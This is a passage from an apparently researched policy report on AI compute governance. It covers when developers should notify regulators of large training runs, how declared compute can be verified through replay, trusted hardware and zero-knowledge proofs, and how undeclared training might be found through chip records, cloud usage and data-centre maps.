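| Start of training | First day | Actual speed of the hardware | Developer has already committed the money |
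| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total | Too late to prevent anything |

They choose the commitment of resources as the point for registration. By then the developer has tested the design and reserved the chips, so it has a good estimate of the run's compute but has not yet used most of it. Their study is inconsistent about how long before training this happens. Its table gives days to two weeks, while its summary gives up to four weeks. The difference matters to an authority that wants to act before training starts, but much less to one that only wants to prepare tests of the finished model, because the run usually lasts for months.

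No one can test a model at this stage, and the developer will find it hard to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a first notice when the developer commits resources, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final.

The European Commission arrived at nearly the same timing. It expects developers to estimate total compute before the main run, so the Act's two-week limit for giving notice starts once that estimate exceeds the threshold. If a developer finished its estimate for a Llama-sized run the day before training, it could file at the end of those two weeks, before the run passed the threshold on the 18th day. If the estimate is too low to require notice, the developer must keep monitoring its compute, including after release.

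### What evidence to send with the notice

Erben and colleagues would ask for five kinds of evidence:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training, and details of the network if the chips are in different places;
- the expected utilisation and the precision of the numbers;
- the method behind the compute estimate and its assumptions, such as the model's design, the amount of data and the expected rate of hardware failures;
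- the shortest and longest likely duration;
- a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date.

An authority could use the chips, utilisation and duration to calculate compute with the hardware formula, or the model's design and amount of data to calculate it with the other formula. It would know from the timeline when to compare the plan with what happened. The European Commission asks only for the estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the developer arrived at it, which may not be enough for an official to redo the calculation.

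Developers regard a model's design and the size of its dataset as trade secrets, more so than the number of chips. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula if a regulator has to choose one, although that formula cannot show how much compute each technique used.

### Why continuous training upsets the timing

For developers to give notice when they commit resources, training must have a beginning. Some developers may move towards updating one model indefinitely, without separate runs. Suppose a model has already been trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 10^23 every week. The model will reach the EU threshold in 20 weeks, without the developer making any decision in that time that looks like the start of a large run.

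Erben and colleagues would move the notice to when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. This developer would have to give notice now if the period were six months, but could wait about seven weeks if it were three. A developer that plans only a month ahead could wait even longer, so the rule would need to set how far ahead developers must look.

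Training a finished model further, over a long stage, poses a milder version of the same problem. The developer already has a design and may need fewer experiments, so preparation can take days instead of weeks. If a different company trained the original model, the developer also needs to know how much compute that company used to tell whether the combined total will cross the threshold.

The European Commission deals with part of this by treating everything a developer does after the main run as work on the same model, so small updates add to the compute total and cannot reset it. But the Act requires notice only when the model meets the condition, so a developer that gave notice at 10^25 FLOP could bring the model's total to 10^26 without giving notice again. The Commission would have to learn of the increase from the technical documentation, which the developer must keep up to date.

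### The case against thresholds, and the reply

Even a perfectly measured training compute total may be a poor indicator of what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most regulation of advanced AI assumes that models become more capable through larger pre-training runs. Writing in early 2025, he pointed to reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs, and to a limited supply of text. One estimate put the world's total at around 300 trillion tokens, while leading models already used about 15 trillion. Companies were turning to *inference-time compute*, having a finished model do more work on each question. If a user has the model write 100 answers and software picks the best, each question takes about 100 times as much compute, but the model's training total does not change.

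Caputo thinks the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover this. His objection is strongest for the compute a model uses after release, which Erben and colleagues also say does not count toward the threshold. It is weaker for training that teaches a model to use the extra time well, since that training is mostly reinforcement learning, which counts under all three sets of rules.

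Better algorithms also weaken thresholds. Researchers once needed a model with about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In a later experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, training on well-made synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% for about 2% more compute. One mathematics test is limited evidence, because small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects. But Erben and colleagues accept that thresholds would stop working as an early warning if developers could keep improving old models with so little extra compute, though they saw no sign of that in 2025.

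It is unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then require less compute. But the compute used for leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate it rises tenfold in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold then covers more and more models, including some no longer near the frontier, and an authority can examine only a limited number. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of covering only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An authority concerned with a fixed level of danger, rather than the frontier, would have reason to lower the threshold instead.

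The usual reply is that a threshold is only "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", as Pistillo and colleagues put it. This answers the complaint about harmless models, but it is a weaker answer for a dangerous model below the threshold, because that model gets no review. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The New York and California definitions have no such alternative, so they would exclude a small but dangerous model however strong the evidence against it.

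## How can a developer prove what a declared run did?

To check a developer's compute total, an authority can compare several estimates of it, repeat parts of the training, rely on a signature from the hardware, or ask for a mathematical proof. The evidence gets roughly stronger in that order, and the methods get further from everyday use. These methods check only the declared run, so none would reveal a second model trained on other chips.

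### Comparing estimates of the same run

The easiest check is to compare the results of the design formula and the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. A twofold difference is weak evidence, because honest estimates can differ by that much. For differences between these two levels, the authority can ask for the inputs to each formula. The AI Act already lets the Commission demand this information, so the check adds little work for a developer beyond the documentation it already has to keep.

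Further estimates make a false figure harder to defend. The Commission could estimate chip-hours from the run's energy use, which developers must also document. It could also estimate compute by testing the finished model. Language models predict unseen text better as training compute rises, and they improve regularly enough that performance roughly indicates how much compute was used. Erben and colleagues suggest this test for spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. It would probably catch only large errors, since better data and algorithms also improve performance.

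But the developer supplies most of these figures and can make them agree. Meta's Llama run used 15.6 trillion tokens and, at 40% utilisation, took about 68 days. If a developer did the same run but declared 4 trillion tokens and 17 days on the same chips, the design formula would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware formula 9.5 × 10^24. Both estimates would fall below the EU threshold, although the true total would be about four times either estimate. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting. To expose the false declaration, the authority would need a record from someone else, such as an electricity supplier or cloud provider, showing that the chips ran for 68 days.

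### How replay works

Training repeats the same kind of step many times. Anyone who has the parameters at the start of a step, its batch of data, the settings and a suitable chip can rerun that step and see whether the result is the same. An inspector can therefore check a sample of steps without repeating the whole run.

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting parameters and training recipe by publishing a *hash* of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It does not disclose the file, but it prevents the developer from swapping the file later.
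2. During training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the parameters and of any other values the software needs to resume, and commits to them in order.
3. Once these commitments are fixed, someone else picks steps at random.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoint and data for each chosen step, and the inspector confirms that they match the published hashes.
5. The inspector reruns the step and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

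The developer must commit to its hashes before it learns which steps the inspector will check, because otherwise it could do only those steps honestly. Developers usually combine their hashes in a *Merkle tree*, which hashes pairs of hashes until a single one, the root, remains. Once a developer has published the root, it can prove that one document belongs to a dataset of billions without showing the others.

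The comparison in the last step is awkward because chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s together first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU (the type of chip that most developers train on) splits long sums among many small processors that may finish in a different order each time, so a rerun can differ slightly from the original even if the developer reported the run honestly. The inspector has to tolerate small differences or require the developer to use a fixed order.

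### How many steps to check

If a fraction *f* of the steps is false and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the steps are false, checking 300 steps chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false step. The length of the run hardly affects this chance. In a run of a million steps, 300 checks repeat only 0.03% of the training.

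Rarer cheating is much harder to find. If 0.1% of the steps are false, 300 checks catch one only 26% of the time, and the inspector needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- Nobody can predict or influence the selection, and the developer has already committed to every step.
- A false step always fails when the inspector reruns it.
- An honest step always passes. If honest steps fail 0.1% of the time, 300 checks will wrongly flag an honest developer 26% of the time.
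- The record begins where training began. A developer that starts from a secretly trained model can pass every check and still leave out the earlier compute. An authority could prevent this by requiring starting parameters that anyone can regenerate from a published random seed.

A developer that wants to understate its compute could hide half the run between two neighbouring checkpoints and declare it all as one step. Random checks would almost certainly miss that one interval. But the parameters would change much more across it than across any other, so an inspector should check the intervals with the largest changes as well as a random sample.

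### Early designs

Jia and colleagues proposed replay for machine learning in 2021 under the name Proof-of-Learning. The developer records its data order, settings and checkpoints. A verifier then repeats selected updates and measures how far the resulting parameters are from the recorded ones.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this idea for governments. In his design, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the parameters in the chip's memory. The developer stores a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that each snapshot came from. Together, the two sides check that the training in the transcript would have produced those parameters, without exposing the developer's secrets.

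Proof-of-Learning only tests the account a developer chooses to give. Shavit's inspectors start from snapshots of what the chips held, so a snapshot with no matching transcript is a warning sign. He aimed to show, with high probability, that none of an owner's chips had contributed to a forbidden run in the past few months.

The design requires governments to track chips from the factory, but Shavit pointed out that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. He presented the design as a list of problems to solve rather than a finished system. Two years later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology was still not available.

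### Replay with a tolerance for rounding

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the recipe. The provider trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and posts their hashes to a blockchain, where it cannot alter them. A committee of verifiers then replays intervals selected using a random number that becomes public only after the hashes are posted.

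The committee compares gradients instead of parameters. A *gradient* is the list of adjustments calculated in a training step, one per parameter. After rerunning an interval, the committee calculates the gradient on the same data at its own endpoint and at the provider's, and accepts the interval if the differences between the two stay within a limit. To set the limit, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, recorded how much the gradients differed, and tripled the result for the tests against cheating. The limit applies to the whole spread of differences, from smallest to largest, because an average could hide a change to a few parameters.

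Su and colleagues tested the system on four existing models. The main one was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, of which they usually trained about 25 million. The committee's check caught every shortcut in the intervals it opened, including a provider that skipped a tenth of each batch and one that secretly calculated at lower precision. They then tested an attacker that knew the limit and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limit allowed. The attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B when there was no check, and none under OVIG. With a check similar to Proof-of-Learning, based on the distance between parameters, the attack succeeded on every target when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

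Saving checkpoints less often greatly reduces storage. For a run of a million steps, saving a checkpoint at every step would take about 91 tebibytes (a tebibyte is 1,024 gibibytes), while saving one every 2,000 steps takes about 46 gibibytes. When a committee of five checked 5% of the intervals at that spacing, verification added 14.3% to the computing.

A run of a million steps has only 500 such intervals, so the committee opens 25 of them, or 5%. If five of the 500 were false, it would have about a 23% chance of picking at least one. OVIG makes up for this low chance by requiring a deposit that the provider loses if an interval fails. Checking 1% of the intervals instead of 5% cuts the extra computing to 3.1%, but raises the deposit needed to deter cheating from about $490 to $2,440 for a very small training job.

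OVIG would need changes before an authority could use it on a leading developer. It relies on an honest party, usually the customer, to set the limit. A company training its own model is both customer and provider, so an outsider would have to set the limit instead. OVIG also has no privacy protection during an audit, so the committee sees the data and the model. Su and colleagues tested fine-tuning rather than a full training run, and they acknowledge that a limit measured in one setting may fail after a large change in the model, software or hardware.

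### Replay on the developer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the privacy problem by running the replay where the training happens. They wanted researchers to be able to trust each other's published results without repeating the work, but an authority could also use the same kind of record.

A program that runs alongside the training writes an entry for every update into a signed chain, where each entry depends on the one before. The entry contains hashes of the data batch and the optimiser's state (the running values that help set the size of each adjustment), and a "sketch" of the parameters before and after the update. To make the sketch, the program multiplies each block of parameters by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result, which is fast enough to do at every update. A change to only a few parameters will alter the sketch.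 A change that leaves the sketch the same has to affect many parameters, which makes it easier to catch on replay.

The program also replays a random sample of the updates, 1% in the main tests. The developer publishes the finished chain, and a verifier can check it on a single processor core without repeating any training. Each entry represents one update, so an authority that knew the compute per update could multiply it by the number of entries to get the total compute.

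Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two GPUs, their system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for the largest model. With 1% of updates checked, it almost always detected changes to the training data that were large enough to corrupt the model. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch, but every altered version they report was detectable from the sketch.

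These results are encouraging, but the scale was tiny. The timing tests covered 100 million tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP for the largest model, which is about one eight-millionth of the EU threshold. Nobody has shown that the overhead stays this low on 16,000 chips.

The bigger weakness is the program that signs the chain, because it runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge, extract or modify it. That assumption may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, but it is much less plausible for a company that has spent $100 million on a run and employs skilled engineers.

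### Signatures from trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can protect such a program better than disguising it can. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip hashes the program's code and signs the hash. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records to confirm that this exact program is running on a genuine chip and that the computer's owner cannot tamper with it. If the program counts training steps, the count is equally hard to fake. The developer keeps the signed record and does not have to reveal its data or model.

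This only works if the manufacturer is honest and competent. A thief with the signing keys, or a government that could compel the company to use them, could produce valid signatures on false statements. Design flaws are also a risk, and Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI workloads inside protected hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, argues that such states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. A national regulator checking a domestic company has an easier task. It needs to trust the chip maker more than it trusts the developer, which is often reasonable, although the developer may be one of the chip maker's largest customers.

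Many chips in use also lack the feature. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), only the newest platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support protected training across processors and GPUs. The H100 and H200 must encrypt data moving in and out, which slows training substantially, and the older A100 has no protected area at all.

Ge and colleagues therefore combine ordinary GPUs with a protected area in the server's central processor (CPU), a feature that is already common. They wanted to certify *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single person's record has much influence on the model. Training software provides it by capping each record's effect and adding random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it.

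In this system, the protected CPU holds the model, generates the noise and applies every update. The GPUs do the heavy work of calculating gradients, and the CPU recalculates a random selection of them. Differentially private training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer this way than it normally does on GPUs. Doing everything inside the protected CPU made language-model training 8 to 9.2 times slower.

The system does not certify compute totals, but a similar one could, because the model changes only when the protected CPU applies an update. The checker would still have to tolerate small differences, because honest CPUs and GPUs round differently, and Ge and colleagues show that a dishonest GPU can hide small manipulations within that tolerance. They limit the total number of such differences the checker will accept.

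The other weakness is that a developer could train a second model outside the protected system and use doctored gradients to steer the certified model towards it. The certified model would then benefit from compute that isn't counted. Ge and colleagues found that doctoring fewer than 50 updates brought little or no benefit in their tests. They also rely on the privacy rules, which cap the effect of each update. Ordinary training need not have such a cap, so doctoring a few updates might achieve more there.

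### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker or to show the inspector any data. The developer's software turns a calculation into a long list of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing about the numbers in the equations.

Producing the proof takes far longer than the training itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview of the computation that proofs require, reports that existing software takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step of light fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving every step of a 68-day run would take about 186 years on the same number of machines. The software also uses exact whole-number arithmetic, so it proves a slightly different calculation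 from the rounded one that the GPUs performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way round both problems in June 2026. Their design combines the random checks of replay with proofs that keep the contents secret:

1. **Prior commitments.** The developer publishes hashes of its training specification, data and starting parameters. An auditor then picks random examples, and the developer proves one complete training step on them, which ties the specification to work that the chips really did.
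2. **Network observation.** A device that the auditor owns hashes the messages between servers during training. Without this outside witness, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.
3. **Hashes of intermediate values.** At every step, the developer hashes six sets of values in each layer of the model and adds them to a public chain.
4. **Challenges.** The auditor picks a step and some values within it. The developer reruns that part on ordinary GPUs and proves that the values match both the published hashes and the declared calculation.

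The proof covers only sampled values. They estimate that this takes about 100,000 times less computation than proving the whole calculation, and they recommend 4,605 samples for each large set of results. By the earlier formula, an auditor would then miss an error affecting 1% of the values about once in 10^20 attempts.

A developer can also commit in advance to a maximum number of FLOP. The proof of each checked step then includes the running total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways of understating compute:

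- If the model has wider layers than the developer declared, its parameters will not fit the declared shape when the auditor asks to see some of them.
- If it has more layers, the hashes will not link up properly and the servers will exchange more data than they should.
- If the developer used more data, some steps will contain examples that are missing from the committed dataset. When half the data are undeclared, seven random checks find this with a probability of 1 − 0.5^7, or about 99%.
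- If it took more steps, the auditor's device will count more exchanges between servers than the declaration implies.

By one estimate, an auditor could make all these checks for $15,000 to $25,000. A broader audit of a $100 million run would cost about $326,000.

The developer's own costs are much larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate them at 2% to 10% of the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a run like Llama's. Of these costs, they measured only the slowdown from making training exactly repeatable, using a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. They estimated the cost of the hashing, as well as the 36 months they expect it would take to reach a deployable proof of concept.

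Nobody has yet built the full system. Nor has anyone produced a zero-knowledge proof of *backpropagation*, the part of training that works out how to adjust the model's parameters, in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use, for a model with even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The claim in their title is therefore a prediction, which they support with a detailed plan.

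The plan also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, so it suits a 2024 model like Llama 3.1 405B better than many newer ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixtures of experts, and developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning and multiple sites. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to extend the plan to all three later without starting again, but each raises its own problems. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates its own training material, so the developer cannot commit to the data in advance.

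*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a possible stopgap. Network devices would hash everything the servers exchange, and the developer would keep the data. The verifier would pick a sample, which the developer would load into an isolated computer at the same site. That computer would repeat the work and release only an answer in an agreed format. Each side would use its own hardware to cross-check the results. The draft sets a cost target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but includes no measurements. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the isolated computer if they become practical.

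### How the methods compare

| Method | What is recorded and who holds it | What a passed check shows | Cost to the developer | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Compute figures and their inputs, held by the developer | The figures are consistent | Little beyond existing paperwork | 23 models |
| Replay by a committee (OVIG) | Public hashes; checkpoints and data held by the provider | Sampled intervals followed the recipe | 14.3% more computing, with 5% checked | Fine-tuning part of a 4-billion-parameter model |
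| Replay on site (Training Witnesses) | A signed chain that the developer publishes | The chain is unbroken and sampled updates were correct | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters, two GPUs |
| Protected CPU with ordinary GPUs | A signed record held by the developer | A known program supervised the training | 4.4% to 14.9% on top of private training | Language models and a small image task |
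| Existing zero-knowledge proofs | Public hashes; data held by the developer | Each proved step was correct | About 1,000 times the original step | Single fine-tuning steps, 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge architecture of June 2026 | Public hashes, plus the auditor's network record | Sampled steps were correct and the total stayed under its cap | 2% to 10%, estimated | None of the full system |

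### When an honest run fails

Chips sometimes make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and expect a run the size of Llama's to contain 100 to 1,000 of them. A silent error looks exactly like a deliberate change, so a dishonest developer could pass off tampering as a chip error.

An authority therefore has to decide beforehand how it will interpret a failed check, because excusing every mismatch as a malfunction would deter nobody and treating every one as fraud would soon punish an honest company. The low-trust system overview proposes testing the system for typical false alarms first, then agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of error or cheating. A domestic regulator could start by asking for more samples from around the failed step. A random chip error should be isolated,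 whereas a developer that hid a large amount of compute would have trouble confining the mismatches to one place.

### The burden of exact repeatability

The zero-knowledge architecture requires training that anyone can repeat bit for bit. Su and colleagues object that this is hard to achieve in optimised training systems, can raise costs and may force developers to change how they train. Every honest developer would have to meet this requirement on every step of every covered run, even though an auditor checks only a few.

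Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' own measurements support the objection. Making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the slowdown grows with longer texts. Those tests left out a common technique that splits each layer across several chips in a server. The best repeatable setting they found for this technique cuts the speed of communication between the chips by 64%. They think this could add 6% to 10% to the time for each step, although much of the delay might overlap with other work.

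They reply that better software can remove most of this. The main cause is the backward pass of attention (the part of the model that relates each token to the others), and researchers have already made its repeatable version 1.28 times as fast. For the communication problem, they propose custom code that always adds numbers in the same order, but they have not built it.

Su and colleagues would tolerate small differences instead of requiring an exact replay. They compared OVIG with a method that achieves exact replay by recording how the chips rounded each result, and calculated that the exact method needed 4.75 times as much extra computing and over 1,100 times as much storage. A tolerance leaves some room for cheating, as Ge and colleagues showed. But an authority that only wants to confirm a compute total can probably accept this, because large deviations produce differences much bigger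 than rounding error. In OVIG's tests, skipping a tenth of each batch produced differences that averaged more than 1,000 times the limit.

Exact repeatability is easier to justify if the authority needs to detect subtle changes, such as a small amount of forbidden training data. If it only needs to verify compute use, some of the most useful evidence does not require rerunning any training. For example, the auditor's network device can count the exchanges between servers and compare them with the declared number of steps.

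## How can undeclared training be found?

Replay, hardware signatures and proofs can check only declared runs. Suppose four companies each register a run and all four runs pass. The authority then knows that the four filings are true, but it would have received the same filings if a fifth company had trained a larger model without declaring it. A register in which every run passes is evidence of compliance only if the authority had a realistic chance of noticing a missing entry.

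To find undeclared training, an authority needs outside information about who could have trained a large model. At 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 32,500 H100 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes about 3,250, which is less than 1% of the 350,000 H100s that Meta announced it was acquiring. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that relatively few companies had clusters large enough to pass the EU threshold, but the number of such companies grows as chips get faster. An authority can look for these chips through the companies that sell them, the companies that rent them out and the sites that could hold them.

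### Chip sales and ownership records

Chip makers, distributors and server makers hold records of their sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would collect several years of these records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Inspectors would use them to check whether mandatory reports covered all the relevant hardware. The proposal assumes that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

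An authority can look for undeclared training by comparing the number of chips a company bought with the number in its cluster filings. If the company bought 50,000 chips and its filings account for 30,000, the authority can ask about the other 20,000. The company may have stored or resold them, or it may be running them at an undeclared site.

Sales records go out of date when the first buyer resells a chip, whereas an ownership register would track the chip through each later transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that makers register every high-performance chip at the factory and that a central database log its serial number, owners, transfers, location and declared use. An international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate could run the database. The paper warns that without routine checks the register could become "symbolic rather than operational".

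*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates trade data analysis as usable now and chip registers as feasible in the near term. Epoch AI, a research group, already publishes datasets on chip owners and on the largest data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites both datasets.

Smuggled chips are the obvious gap. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill that cleared the Senate would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information brings in.

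The US Congress is also close to requiring some tracking of exported chips. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism on such chips that shows whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. The March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits and location signals from the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The department would also write rules on reporting unauthorised moves and changes of end user, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

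The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

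The Act is not yet law. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Even if passed, the Act would cover only chips that go abroad, so an American regulator would learn nothing from it about chips that an American developer buys and runs at home.

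### Cloud customers and their usage

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what these records contain, drawing partly on interviews with six providers.

Cloud providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses for know-your-customer checks, but a customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers make the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer or its ultimate owners. This is practical because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers identify all their foreign customers, but not domestic ones, and report any foreign customer that trained a very large model.

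Once the provider knows who the customer is, it can estimate what the customer did without opening any files. To estimate the size of the work, it can put the chips and hours on the bill into the hardware formula. The result is a *compute budget*, the most compute the customer could have used on any single run.

For example, a bill for 20,000 H100 chips for 50 days implies about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough to train a model well above the EU threshold. Even at full 16-bit speed throughout, the chips would have performed only 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run above 10^26 on these chips would have required lower precision.

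A provider can first judge the type of work from the hardware configuration. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on one very fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The provider can then look at how the chips behave. In large-scale training, they work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little internet traffic, whereas a model serving the public has to receive questions and send answers.

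| Record | What it helps to establish | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Identity | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Size and likely type of work | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Size and type | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
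| Activity of the chips inside each server | Size and type | Some did | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | Exact content | No | Not applicable |

How a computing job behaves is weaker evidence of training than the customer's bill. In one experiment, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on far more uniform hardware and software than real customers use. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error leads to a false report to a regulator. They suggest that the customer first declare the purpose of the work, and that the provider then check the declaration against its records and follow up on doubtful cases.

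A data centre could go further and log everything it runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart describe a log in which the operator records whether each job was training or inference (running a finished model), which model and project it belonged to, and how large it was. They regard know-your-customer rules as a step towards such a log. But they think an operator could probably falsify the entries, because nobody reruns the work to check them.

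### When the provider is also the developer

A cloud bill is credible because the provider loses revenue if it understates the hours, and the customer will dispute the bill if it overstates them. Neither protection exists when a developer such as Google trains in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues also worry about close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, which they argue have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both companies gain from fast progress.

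Some proposals would treat a company's internal use of its own chips like a customer's use, so that the company has to keep the same records. They would also add whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and possibly a licence for the provider. An internal log would still be weaker evidence than a bill, so an authority should compare it with a record the company did not write, such as an electricity account.

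Another obstacle for the EU is that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, by an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or depend on other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage records and submit them as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer support a declaration, but a company with an undeclared run has no reason to ask for the records. Developers can also split training across several providers or sites, in which case no single provider's records cover the whole run.

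### Maps of large clusters

A map of clusters would include data centres whose owners don't rent computing power from others. It could draw on companies' announcements and on a reporting duty like the one in the revoked American order. Erben and colleagues also propose that chip sellers disclose large transactions, which would help to show who owns each cluster. They mention satellite images, remote sensing and energy tracking as ways to find unreported sites.

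Electricity use can help reveal undeclared training. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and governments can share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

Smaller sites are much harder to find by their power demand. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 300,000 of them need about 210 megawatts before cooling, but the 3,250 that could pass the EU threshold in 90 days need only about 2.3 megawatts. A cluster of that size should still appear in existing filings, because EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance, including installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. The reported figures, as listed by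 Heim and colleagues, do not include the type of chip, so an official could not tell an AI cluster from a bank's servers without asking.

A cluster map also doesn't show what the chips are being used for, so a company could still train an undeclared model in a fully reported data centre.

### Detecting training from built-in readings

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether measurements of a chip can answer that question. Both experiments rely on the inspector already knowing where the chip is, so the measurements would help account for how a known cluster's time was used but would not find a hidden cluster.

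In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used *telemetry*, the readings a chip reports about itself, to detect hidden training. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of the nine contains any of the model or its data. Training should look different from inference in these readings because it takes about three times as much computation per token.

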